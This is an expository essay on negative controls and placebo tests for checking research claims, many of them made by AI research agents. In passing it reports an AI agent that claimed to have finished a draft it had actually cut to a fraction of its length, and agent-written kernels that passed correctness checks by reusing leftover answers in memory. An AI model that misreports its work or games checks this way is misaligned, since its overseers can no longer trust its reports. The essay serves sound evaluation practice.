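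Five tries were enough partly because the photographs in the dataset fell into only about 40 groups, such as airplanes, giraffes and tennis, and the same groups appeared in the training and test data. When Shirakawa and colleagues left a group out of training, the model's predictions often never matched that group.

The title *Phantom Evidence* refers to this gap between the possible and the likely. A viewer who imagines a million different pictures will think a lucky match has a one-in-a-million chance. If the generator actually produces about 50 kinds of picture, a lucky match happens about 1 time in 50. With a power of 0.9, the viewer believes the likelihood ratio is 900,000 when it is really 45. Kamitani and Shirakawa define phantom evidence as the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and selection and leakage make it larger. Phantom evidence has no absolute value because the million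 is a guess about what viewers assume, but a control can measure the false-positive probability.

Picking the original from a set of candidates can also go wrong. Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima reported in 2024 that they had reconstructed pictures people had only imagined. In the *FAQ (English)* on their website, they say that they identified the right image from their reconstructions 75.3% of the time, compared with 50.3% for an older method and 50% for guessing. They scored each method with the similarity measure it was based on, which they considered the fair way to compare them.

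Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research*, call this circular, because the method adjusts each picture until it does well on the same measure. They made pictures using only one of the method's two sets of features. The pictures looked very different from the targets, but the targets could still be identified from them about 75% of the time when the comparison used the same features. When the comparison used pixels, accuracy fell almost to chance. Pixel comparison is a harsh test, since a picture with the right content in the wrong place can fail it. The analysis covered only ten images, but it shows that the 75% could arise without a close visual resemblance.

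### Limits of the framework

A false-positive rate applies only to the null condition under which it was measured. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) recommend two such conditions in *Seeing Without Seeing*, a review of research on imagined pictures. Both replace the brain data for one picture with data recorded for another, which can be any other picture in the first control but must be from the same category in the second. Suppose a decoder can recognise "animal" but not which animal. Its score drops in the first control, so it appears to be using the brain data properly, but stays the same in the second, which shows that it never captured the particular picture. With ten equal categories, such a decoder would still win 95% of comparisons between the right picture and a random alternative.

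The auxiliary loss has the same ambiguity. Retraining the original model with new random seeds tests whether luck could produce the gain. Adding the auxiliary loss but scrambling its entity labels also tests whether any extra loss would produce the same gain, so an agent's claim could pass the first control and fail the second.

Rewolinski and colleagues found that the choice of negative control can change whether a real dataset passes. They replaced the shuffled data with data in which the explanatory variables accounted for 1% of the variation in the outcome, to represent an effect too small to matter. Of the five datasets that had passed both checks, two no longer did, because the agent tended to answer "yes" for the tiny effect as well.

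Kamitani and Shirakawa accept this limit. They ask researchers to report the null condition along with the rate, and to replace "the claim is false" with specific rival explanations that a control can reproduce. They concede that in some fields nobody can remove the claimed cause without changing everything else, and that the best available answer is to compare several imperfect controls.

Low power is a second weakness. If a true claim looks convincing only 20% of the time, the ratio in the running example falls from 45 to 10, even though the negative control gives the same result. Making the test stricter often makes both true and false claims less likely to look convincing. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026) observed this with four agents that built forecasts of financial returns and judged whether they would beat a simple historical average. When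 no real predictor existed, all four reported success more often than a conventional statistical test did. Adding a sentence specifying a 5% significance level reduced the three commercial agents' false positives but also made them miss more real predictors. At equal false-positive rates, none of the three was clearly better than the conventional test. Kamitani and Shirakawa agree that their emphasis on the denominator is an approximation for experiments with high power, and that in other experiments researchers should aim to raise the whole ratio.

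The number of attempts is often unknown, and without it nobody can use the selection formula to correct a published result. Even a complete log doesn't show how many attempts were independent. Kamitani and Shirakawa reply that the formula shows where false positives come from but doesn't give an exact correction. They ask for a record of the analyses and the rule for choosing between them, and would treat any count of attempts as a minimum. Preregistration (fixing the analysis in advance) avoids the problem where it is practical.

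The prior is just as uncertain, and it can matter more than anything the control measures. With a likelihood ratio of 45, a convincing claim has an 83% chance of being true if 10% of an agent's ideas are right, but only a 31% chance if 1% are. Kamitani and Shirakawa respond that people who disagree about the prior can still share the likelihood ratio and apply it to their own priors. This is a good reason to report the ratio separately, but a reader still needs a prior to decide whether to believe the claim.

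Finally, the main example comes from the theorists' own field and largely from their own work. Both co-wrote the two critical studies of image reconstruction, and the older method that did well in the 2024 study came from Kamitani's laboratory. They disclose that they chose the example from several candidates and that the 2025 reanalysis is not independent of them. Zhang and colleagues, who work elsewhere, adopt the idea of a control without brain signal but decline to base any conclusion on the reanalysis alone. The general argument does not depend on this dispute, because it follows from probability theory. Other groups ran the experiments that removed the signal from agents' data.

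## Removing the signal: scrambled data, sham treatments and empty submissions

There are three common ways to build a null condition. For a claim about a pattern, such as a link between a gene and a disease, a researcher can scramble the data so that the supposed pattern disappears. For a claim about a method, such as a new way of training a model, they can replace the treatment with a sham. For any claim that depends on an automatic score, they can submit an empty answer to see how the scoring program responds.

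### Permutation tests

The usual way to scramble data is a permutation test, which compares the real result with results from many shuffled copies of the data:

1. Choose a statistic, such as test accuracy, and the number of shuffled copies, B, before looking at any results.
2. Run the whole procedure on the real data and record the statistic.
3. Shuffle the labels, so that each example keeps its inputs but receives another example's label. Run the whole procedure again and record the statistic.
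4. Repeat step 3 with a fresh shuffle each time until there are B shuffled results.
5. Count the shuffled results that are at least as good as the real one. If there are b of them, the p-value is

p = (1 + b) / (1 + B).

The 1s in the formula stand for the real data. If the labels have nothing to do with the inputs, the real labelling is just one more shuffle, and each of the 1 + B results is equally likely to be the best. With 19 shuffles, the real result has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first by luck, so p can be no lower than 0.05, and it gets that low only if the real result beats every shuffle. Reaching 0.01 takes at least 99 shuffles, and 0.001 at least 999. Without the 1s, a result that beat every shuffle would have p = 0, which would rule out luck entirely, and no finite number of shuffles can do that.

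After 19 shuffled runs with no false positives, the p-value is 0.05, but the agent's procedure could still have a false-positive rate above 5%, since the 95% upper bound on that rate is about 15%. The p-value is enough for judging one claim, because a test of this kind wrongly approves a false claim at most one time in 20. Someone deciding how far to trust the agent's next hundred claims needs the bound, and lowering it takes more runs.

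Compute limits the number of shuffles. If an agent tried twenty versions of its auxiliary loss, 19 shuffles of the whole procedure take 380 training runs. If three of the first few shuffles match the real result, the test can stop early, because p can no longer fall below 4/20 = 0.2.

### What to shuffle together

A shuffle should destroy the claimed link and leave everything else as it was. Shuffling each row separately often destroys too much.

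Suppose an agent claims that its classifier can detect a disease from brain scans. The agent had ten scans from each of 40 patients and split the scans at random, so most patients have scans in both the training set and the test set. The classifier can score well by recognising patients and recalling their diagnoses. If a researcher shuffles the diagnoses scan by scan, a patient's scans no longer share a diagnosis, so recognising the patient doesn't help. Accuracy drops to chance, and the claim appears to pass. If the researcher instead gives all ten of a patient's scans the same new diagnosis, the classifier still scores well, which exposes the mistake.

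Shuffling whole patients leaves fewer possible shuffles. With three ill patients and three healthy ones, there are only 20 ways to assign the diagnoses, so p cannot fall below 0.05 however many scans each patient has.

Differences between hospitals cause a similar problem. If one hospital treats most of the ill patients and has its own type of scanner, a classifier can guess the diagnosis from traces of the scanner. Shuffling the diagnoses within each hospital keeps its share of ill patients the same. The shortcut then works equally well on the shuffled data, so a classifier will score higher on the real data only if it does more than recognise the scanner. If each treatment was given to either everyone or no one in a hospital, the researcher should shuffle whole hospitals.

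In a time series, neighbouring values resemble each other, so two unrelated series that both drift slowly can look correlated. Shuffling single days removes the drift and makes the correlation in the unshuffled data seem exceptional. Shuffling blocks of consecutive days keeps most of the drift if the blocks are long enough.

Some data contain unintended copies. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap*, tested automatic players of a shooting game and used random seeds to create different games. Their scripted player produced only 103 distinct games from 200 seeds, because 98 of the seeds led to the same game. They therefore count each distinct game once, since counting the copies separately would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

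### Why the shuffle must come before feature selection

Suppose an agent has 5,000 gene measurements for each of 50 patients, and none of the genes is related to the disease. The agent picks the 20 genes that correlate most strongly with the diagnosis, then trains a classifier on some of the patients and tests it on the others. With 5,000 genes to choose from, the best 20 will have correlations of about 0.4 or more by chance. Because the agent used all 50 patients to choose them, these correlations also hold among the test patients, so the classifier does well on the test. This is leakage, because the test patients' diagnoses influenced the choice of genes.

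A researcher who shuffles the diagnoses after the agent has chosen the 20 genes will miss the leakage. The genes match the real diagnoses by chance but not the shuffled ones, so accuracy on the shuffled data falls to about 50%. The real result beats every shuffle, and the permutation test appears to confirm a finding that is pure noise. If the researcher shuffles first, the agent finds 20 new genes that match by chance in each shuffled copy and reaches a similar accuracy each time, so the real result does not stand out.

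An agent may also choose a test informally, after plotting the data and noticing a pattern, and the final script may not show this. The safest approach is to shuffle the data before the agent opens the file and to give each shuffled copy to a new session with no memory of the earlier ones.

### Sham models and random labels

Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how neural networks work, have good reason to use shams because their methods often produce pictures and descriptions that look convincing. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a classifier's answer. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether these maps depended on the classifier at all in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones in one test and trained a classifier on shuffled labels in another.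 A map that explains what a model has learned should change in both cases.

Maps from Gradients and GradCAM passed these tests, while maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the two failing methods as essentially edge detectors. An edge detector can draw the outline of a bird without any model, even though the outline looks like an explanation of why a model answered "bird".

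However, whether a method passes the random-model test depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with several objects in each image, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation now passed, because it highlighted the relevant object for a trained model and produced a visibly different map for a random one. When an image contains a single object, a good map and an edge detector highlight mostly the same pixels, so the original test may have been unfair to the method.

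*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) uses random labels to test probes. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal activations. High accuracy might mean that the activations contain grammatical information, or only that the probe learned the task from its training labels. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary receives one of 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it wherever it appears. A probe can do well on this task only by memorising each word's tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

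A simple linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. The larger probe can memorise so well that its score on the real tags is weak evidence about the language model. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units reduced accuracy on the random tags to 80.6% and barely affected accuracy on the real ones. The control also changed a comparison between two layers of the language model. The first layer had slightly higher accuracy on the real tags, but the second had higher selectivity.

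Random tags are an imperfect null condition. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they remove ambiguity. For example, "run" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same tag in the control task. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when the language model had random weights. Selectivity therefore reflects the language model as well as the probe, probably because some activations make it easier to tell which word is present. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents selectivity as a check on probes.

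More recently, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar test to sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to a concept. To check, they often have a language model describe each feature and then measure how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

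Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Features from the random models often scored about as well as features from the trained ones, although the gap was wider in the smallest models. In a stricter control, the researchers replaced the numbers representing each word in the trained models with fresh noise every time the word appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. This suggests that the random models' scores came from patterns in the text, which even an untrained network can pass on.

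The random models' features were simpler, though, and tended to respond to one or a few specific words, whereas features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range. The usual score did not reflect this difference, but a measure of how many different words activated a feature did. Heap and colleagues conclude that the score is insufficient, not that features from trained models are meaningless.

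Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, fixed parts of the autoencoder at or near random values and trained the rest normally, so these restricted versions still learned something. They scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing a model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained autoencoders.

The same paper includes a positive control that uses artificial activations built from 3,200 known features. In the more realistic version, some features were much rarer than others. Three of the four autoencoder designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, although their reconstructions accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features.

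### Random rewards

More strangely, random rewards made some models better at maths. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes several answers to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct rewards with worse ones and kept the rest of the training the same. The table shows the results for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of them.

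| Reward | Answers that earn it | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the known answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the model's most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Any answer, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Those that put something in a box, as the instructions ask | 13.8 |

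Rewarding answers at random, with a probability of 70%, 30% or even 0.1%, also eventually brought large gains. With a probability of zero, the model did not change, as expected, because it had no rewards to learn from.

Outside the Qwen family, random and incorrect rewards almost never helped. Llama models from Meta and OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI mostly stayed the same or got worse. Shao and colleagues also tried two published training methods that work well on Qwen models, and found that they often did not improve other models. A researcher who had tested such a method only on Qwen could easily have overestimated how well it works.

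Part of the explanation is that Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers. It could not run the code, but those answers were more often correct. Training with random rewards raised the share to over 90%. Making the model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Shao and colleagues attribute the increase in Python use under random rewards to clipping, a limit on how much a training step can change the probability of an output. They argue that clipping favours outputs that were already likely, even when the rewards contain no information.

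Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose instead that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer set of problems, Qwen's rate was zero. Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have memorised. Correct rewards brought steady gains on these, but random rewards did not reliably help. The standard chat format also lowered the model's MATH-500 score before it was trained with rewards, so part of the apparent gain came from adapting to the format.

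Contamination cannot explain every case. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) report that random rewards also improve Llama models, and calculate that the clipping effect is too weak to explain the gains. They suggest that stronger models benefit more because they write fewer wrong answers for a random reward to reinforce.

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that random rewards produced gains on artificially generated problems, which the model could not have memorised. They compared two versions of an OLMo model, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, after training on more selective data had begun. Both trained on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. When the earlier version had written the answers, it gained 0.6 points on average and the later version gained 4.5. Answer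 quality could not explain the difference, so something about the later version made it more responsive to this training.

The instructions also mattered. When Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions with random text but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best run's score rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, no run scored above 23%. *Checking the Checkers*, a review from October 2026, considers the cause of the gains an open question, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings.

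Random-reward runs also vary widely. In the comparison of the two OLMo versions, one run raised the later version's score from 13.5% to 80.0%, although the average gain was 4.5 points. A single run is therefore a poor control. If it happens to do badly, the researcher will think that the agent's reward works. Reporting only the best of sixteen runs, on the other hand, will exaggerate what random rewards can do.

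### What a surviving effect proves

Suppose an agent reports that its new reward improves Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21 points on MATH-500. Training with random rewards improves the model by as much, so the result is not evidence that the content of the new reward matters.

This does not prove that the claimed cause has no effect. In the original experiment, correct rewards raised the score by 7.7 points more than random ones did. They also had a clear advantage on the 2025 edition of AIME, a maths competition whose problems were written after the models' training data ended. The other rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. The real result should therefore be compared with the null results. Subtracting one from the other gives only a rough estimate of the cause's contribution, because correct and random rewards may both work partly by encouraging the model to write code.

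When an effect survives the removal of the signal, the proposed explanation loses its support, but the improvement may still be real. After training on random rewards, the model did solve more of the problems, and that might be enough for someone who only wants a higher score on similar problems.

A single null condition also does not identify the real cause. Contamination, clipping and the model's existing abilities could all explain why random rewards help on MATH-500. Wu and colleagues needed new problems to test for contamination, and Mao and colleagues needed identical answers to test whether the model itself mattered. An effect may also disappear because the researcher removed more than the claimed cause. For example, shuffling scan by scan also stops a classifier from recognising patients.

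### Empty submissions

A scoring program needs a negative control too. The simplest is a submission that does nothing and should fail. Zhu and colleagues tried this in 2025 on tau-bench, which tests AI agents as customer service representatives. The benchmark's scorer mainly compares the company's database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state. Some customers ask for things that the company's rules forbid, and the right response is to leave the database unchanged. An agent that did nothing passed those tasks and scored 38% on the airline part of the benchmark, more than an agent built on GPT-4o.

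The 38 points can't simply be subtracted from every agent's score, because a working agent can wrongly grant a forbidden request and fail a task that the do-nothing agent passes. But a score of 40% could come from an agent that handles many requests well or from one that hardly acts, and readers can't tell which from the total alone. Benchmark designers can report the do-nothing score next to the others and separately list the tasks that require no change. They can also require the agent to explain the refusal to the customer, which a do-nothing agent cannot do.

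The AI CUDA Engineer shows what can happen without such a test. Sakana AI, the company behind The AI Scientist, presented this agent in February 2025. It rewrote kernels, the small programs that run on graphics chips, and Sakana reported that its versions were often 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones. Outside programmers soon found that some of the fastest kernels did not do the required calculation. The evaluation ran a trusted program first, and a new kernel's output could be stored in memory that still held the trusted program's answer. A kernel could then pass the correctness check without calculating the answer itself.

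An empty kernel, which reserves memory for its output and then stops, would probably have exposed the flaw in minutes. It should fail the correctness check, but because the right answer was left over in memory, it would have passed with an enormous speedup. A second useful control is an exact copy of the standard program, which should show a speedup of 1. Any other result means the timing is wrong.

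Sakana acknowledged the flaw within days and tightened its correctness and timing checks. Later in 2025, it released a more robust benchmark for such programs. Anyone designing a similar test can also fill the output memory with meaningless values before each run, so that a kernel cannot pass by reusing an old answer left there.

### Controls for agents' own analysis scripts

Agents also write the scripts that analyse their results, and those scripts can have similar flaws. In the shooting-game project, Shin and colleagues used agents running Claude and GPT-6 models to propose experiments, write code, monitor runs and draft analyses. Every analysis script had to run on positive and negative controls before it was used on the results. The researchers also fixed the hypotheses and success criteria in advance, and an automatic check compared every number in the paper with the logged games.

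They tested their measurements in a similar way before training any players. To check one important measure, the share of shots that hit a target, they compared scripted players whose results should clearly differ. A careful player hit 99.7% of the time, one that fired at anything within 15 degrees of its aim hit 31.9%, and one with a half-second delay never hit. A measure that could not separate these players would have been useless for detecting smaller differences.

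The project's checks caught a statistic that wrongly counted decisions made after a player had run out of ammunition, and a draft that an agent had cut from 7,545 words to about 1,100 while reporting that it had finished the job. The paper does not compare projects with and without controls, so it cannot show how much the controls contributed.

Shin and colleagues' self-test missed a fault in their program, which replayed recorded games under controlled delays. They tested it against an older program that handled delays in the same unrealistic way, so the test could not reveal the problem. They had also decided in advance to compare the replays with the original games and to reject the program if fewer than 90% matched. None of the 150 replays matched. In 124 of them, the program recorded more kills than shots because it did not count shots fired while a button was held down. The researchers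 discarded the results as evidence about real-time play.

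## Checking where the effect should be absent

When an agent explains why its method works, the explanation usually implies that the method should make no difference in some cases. A researcher can use those cases as negative controls by looking for the effect there, without scrambling the data or adding a sham treatment. Researchers in medicine and economics developed many of these checks because they often study treatments that weren't assigned at random.

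### Control outcomes and control exposures

Epidemiologists call a supposed cause the exposure and a supposed effect the outcome. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, who popularised the term "negative control" in epidemiology in 2010, distinguished two kinds. A negative control outcome is something the exposure cannot cause, and a negative control exposure is something that cannot cause the outcome. The researcher repeats the analysis with the control in place of the real outcome or exposure. Any association must then come from bias or chance.

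Suppose people who take vitamin pills have fewer heart attacks, perhaps only because they are more careful. Deaths in road accidents would be a suitable control outcome, since caution can prevent them but vitamin pills cannot. Regular eye tests would be a suitable control exposure, since careful people are more likely to have their eyes tested, but the tests cannot prevent heart attacks.

*Negative controls and how to use them* defines a negative control as one that has no causal link to the variable of interest but shares the suspected bias. Being struck by lightning meets the first condition, because pills cannot prevent it, but fails the second, because caution makes little difference to the risk. Finding no link between pills and lightning would therefore not show that the bias is absent. Researchers cannot test the second condition directly, so they have to argue for it. The guidance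 paper cites a review of 184 studies with negative controls, in which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias.

Researchers can also look for the effect in a population where it should be absent. *Placebo Tests for Causal Inference* (Eggers, Tuñón and Dafoe, 2023) describes a study of Russian television in Ukraine before the 2014 election. Areas with better reception of Russian news voted more for pro-Russian parties, but they might have done so anyway. The study found no such pattern among owners of satellite televisions, who did not depend on ground transmitters. It also found none for reception of Russian sports channels, which served as a control exposure.

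### Protection before the flu season

Many studies have found that older people who get a flu vaccine are much less likely to die during the flu season. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (2006) tested this finding on 72,527 people aged 65 and over, followed for eight years. It compared vaccinated and unvaccinated people before, during and after each flu season. A flu vaccine can prevent few deaths when there is hardly any flu, so deaths outside the season are a negative control outcome.

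| Period | Relative risk of death (95% interval) | Relative risk of a hospital stay for pneumonia (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

A relative risk of 0.39 means that vaccinated people had 39% of the risk that unvaccinated people had. The vaccine seemed to work best before the flu arrived. The researchers concluded that healthier people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain all of the apparent protection during the season. The usual remedy, adjusting for illnesses in people's medical records, moved every estimate further from 1, so it did not remove the bias.

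The bias probably fades over the winter, because some people who are too ill to get vaccinated die soon afterwards. If it faded at a steady rate, bias alone would produce a relative risk during the season of about √(0.39 × 0.74) = 0.54 for death and √(0.72 × 0.95) = 0.83 for pneumonia. The observed values, 0.56 and 0.82, are almost the same. This estimate is rough, since nobody knows how quickly the bias faded. The vaccine may still have saved lives, but nobody can tell how many from a comparison with this much bias.

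Some researchers doubted that the control was valid. The review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* reports two suggestions, that some flu circulates just outside the season and that an infection can raise the risk of death for months. Either could allow the vaccine to prevent deaths out of season, but neither explains why it seemed to work best before the season. Others pointed out that frail people often do get vaccinated. When a later study compared people in a way that imitated random assignment, the out-of-season effect disappeared, which supports the bias explanation.

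### Falsification end points

Prasad and Jena, in *Prespecified Falsification End Points* (2013), ask researchers to name such control outcomes before they analyse the data. Their main example is a group of drugs that reduce stomach acid. Several studies had linked these drugs to pneumonia, which was plausible because bacteria may grow more easily when there is less acid. But people who took them also had more urinary tract infections, osteoarthritis, flare-ups of rheumatoid arthritis, blood clots in deep veins and chest pain. The drugs are unlikely to cause all of these. Users may be less healthy in ways their records don't show, or doctors who readily prescribe the drugs may also readily diagnose other conditions.

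Chest pain is probably the weakest of these controls, because heartburn can cause it and is also a reason to take the drugs. The other conditions make a stronger case together than any would alone. Prasad and Jena also discuss studies which found that obesity and smoking spread between friends. Similar analyses suggested that acne, headaches and even height spread in the same way.

Prasad and Jena suggest three or four control outcomes, each common enough to give a clear result. They also recommend a positive control, which they call a verification analysis. For example, a study that reports a new side effect of clopidogrel, a drug against blood clots, should also detect bleeding in the gut, a known side effect. If it doesn't, something may be wrong with the choice of patients.

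### Placebo dates and places

Economists use placebo tests, which *Placebo tests deserve a model, not just a glance* (2026) defines as the same analysis applied to data in which the treatment did not occur. To check the effect of a policy introduced in 2021, for example, a researcher might use only data from before 2021 and pretend that the policy began in 2017. An apparent effect in 2017 would suggest that the affected regions were already following a different trend. The researcher can also pretend that the policy applied in a region that never adopted it.

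One false date can expose a problem, but measuring how often a method fails takes many. Bertrand, Duflo and Mullainathan (2004), in *How Much Should We Trust Differences-in-Differences Estimates?*, invented laws, assigned them at random to US states, and estimated their effect on women's wages. They used differences-in-differences, a popular method that compares the change in states with a law to the change in other states. At the 5% level, about 5% of the imaginary laws should have appeared to have a significant effect, but with some versions of the method as many as 45% did. Wages in a state change slowly from year to year, so twenty years of data contain much less independent information than the usual formula for standard errors assumes.

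Researchers can also use the invented laws to correct the test. Bertrand and colleagues suggest comparing the estimate for the real law with the spread of estimates for the invented ones, just as a permutation test compares a real result with shuffled ones. If 45% of the invented laws yield an estimate at least as large, the real estimate is unremarkable, whatever its original p-value.

### How much a passed test is worth

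A control passes if the researcher finds no effect where there should be none. Whether this is good evidence depends on how likely the control was to fail if the study was flawed. Eggers and colleagues express this with Bayes's rule. Suppose a researcher runs n independent placebo tests and x of them fail. Each test fails with probability p₀ if the study's assumptions hold and with probability p₁ if they do not. The odds that the assumptions hold are then multiplied by

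[p₀^x (1 − p₀)^(n−x)] / [p₁^x (1 − p₁)^(n−x)].

The table applies the formula with p₀ = 0.05 and three values of p₁.

| Result | Weak tests (p₁ = 0.15) | Moderate tests (p₁ = 0.5) | Strong tests (p₁ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, passed | 1.1 | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| One test, failed | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Four tests, all passed | 1.6 | 13 | 509 |
| Four tests, one failed | 0.47 | 0.69 | 6.7 |

Four weak tests provide less evidence than one moderate test. With four strong tests, a study that fails one is still more credible than it was before testing, because a flawed study would probably have failed most of them. These figures overstate the evidence if the tests are not independent, and controls that use the same people or the same trained model are rarely independent.

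A weak test often passes only because it is imprecise. Hartman and Hidalgo (2018), in *An Equivalence Approach to Balance and Placebo Tests*, therefore recommend starting from the assumption that the placebo effect is large enough to matter and requiring evidence to reject it. The researcher decides in advance on the largest effect that would be harmless, and the control passes only if the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. A small or noisy control fails by default because its interval is too wide.

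Even a precise control can mislead, for example because of the measurement errors that *Negative controls* describes. The guidance paper adds that negative controls are sometimes poor at detecting biases that make a real effect look smaller, and that positive controls may detect these biases better.

### Empirical calibration

With enough negative controls, a researcher can estimate how large the bias usually is and allow for it. In *Interpreting observational studies*, Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014) did this for three common study designs, using the medical records of millions of patients. They repeated published studies of isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug suspected of causing liver injury, and sertraline, an antidepressant suspected of causing bleeding in the stomach and upper gut.

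They then applied each design to drugs that do not cause the injury being studied, according to labels, a reference book and published studies. About 5% of these drugs should have shown a statistically significant effect by chance.

| Study design | Significant negative controls | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of people who did and did not take the drug | 17 of 34 | 2 of 34 |
| Comparison of people who did and did not have the injury | 33 of 46 | 5 of 46 |
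| Comparison of the same people on and off the drug | 33 of 46 | 3 of 46 |

The calibration assumes that the bias varies from drug to drug according to a bell curve. Write y for the logarithm of a drug's estimated effect (an odds ratio or a rate ratio) and τ for its standard error. From the negative controls, the researchers estimated the average bias μ and its standard deviation σ. A conventional test divides y by τ, but the calibrated test uses

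z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²).

This subtracts the average bias and adds the uncertainty about the bias (σ) to the sampling error (τ). A larger study reduces τ but not σ, so a huge sample no longer makes a slightly biased estimate look certain.

In the second design, sertraline had an odds ratio of 2.2, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 2.5. Its logarithm is 0.79, with a standard error of about 0.07, so the conventional z is about 11, which would normally be overwhelming evidence of an effect. But the average bias was 0.90 on the log scale, so a harmless drug would typically have an odds ratio of about 2.5. With σ = 0.35, the calibrated z is about −0.3, and the p-value rises from below 0.001 to 0.71. Sertraline looked no more dangerous than drugs that do not cause bleeding. The isoniazid result remained significant after calibration, with a p-value of 0.01.

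Schuemie and colleagues also collected estimates from the abstracts of 4,970 observational studies, of which 82% were statistically significant. If the bias in these studies averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.25, only 38% would remain significant, so at least 54% of the significant findings would disappear. This is an extrapolation, because nobody ran negative controls for those studies, but the assumed spread is fairly modest. All three designs that Schuemie and colleagues tested had a larger one.

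Even a small bias can matter. *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, a large cohort study from October 2026, used 22 negative control outcomes. The typical bias was only about 6% in either direction, yet 10 of the 22 controls were significant before calibration. After calibration, none of the controls was significant, and neither was any of the eight skin diseases under study.

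Calibration makes real effects harder to detect, and it depends on choosing controls with a realistic amount of bias. Schuemie and colleagues give the example of a study on diet, where other foods would be good controls but the last digit of a person's postcode would not. The digit has nothing to do with health, so its bias would be zero, and a set of such controls would make any study look sound.

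### Predictions from an agent's stated mechanism

The same reasoning applies to machine learning, where researchers can often find suitable controls within an existing test set. If an auxiliary loss helps by improving entity tracking, it should not help with questions that require no tracking. The table gives other examples.

| The agent's explanation | Where the gain should be absent | What could still produce a gain there |
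|---|---|---|
| The model tracks entities better | Questions that involve no people or objects to track | Better tuning or steadier training |
| The model can use longer inputs | Inputs that already fitted within the old limit | The extra training that came with the change |
| A filter removes wrongly labelled training examples | Training sets whose labels experts have already checked | A better learning rate for the new method |
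| A classifier detects a disease in brain scans | Healthy people at a hospital that treats many patients with the disease | Recognising the hospital's scanner |

The last column matters as much as the middle one, because it gives the reason to expect that the control shares the suspected bias. Someone can derive such a prediction in five steps before seeing any results for the control cases:

1. Write the mechanism as one sentence that names the change, what it does inside the model, and which answers should improve.
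2. List other explanations for the overall gain.
3. Find cases where the stated mechanism has nothing to act on but the other explanations still apply.
4. Check that the score has room to rise in those cases and that there are enough of them.
5. Decide how large a gain would still count as absent, and what to conclude if the gain is larger.

Mistakes in the third and fourth steps can make the control wrongly fail or wrongly pass. A question that mentions no names may still require the model to follow "the red box" through a story. The auxiliary loss could then help for the reason the agent gave, and the control would wrongly fail. If the questions without entities are so easy that both models answer 98% of them correctly, there is almost no room for a gain, and the control would pass even if better tuning were the real cause. Someone who has not seen the models' answers should sort the questions,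 so that the answers don't bias the sorting.

Sample size is often the main difficulty. Suppose the original gain was 14 more right answers on 1,000 test questions, of which 600 involve entities and 400 do not. If the agent's explanation is correct, all 14 should be among the 600, a gain of 2.3 points there and none elsewhere. If the real cause is better tuning, the gain might be about 1.4 points in both groups. But if exactly one of the two models is right on 10% of the questions, the standard error of the gain on 400 questions is about √(0.10/400), or 1.6 points, so the control could not reliably distinguish 1.4 points from zero. That would take about 4,000 questions without entities, and several training runs to rule out luck in training.

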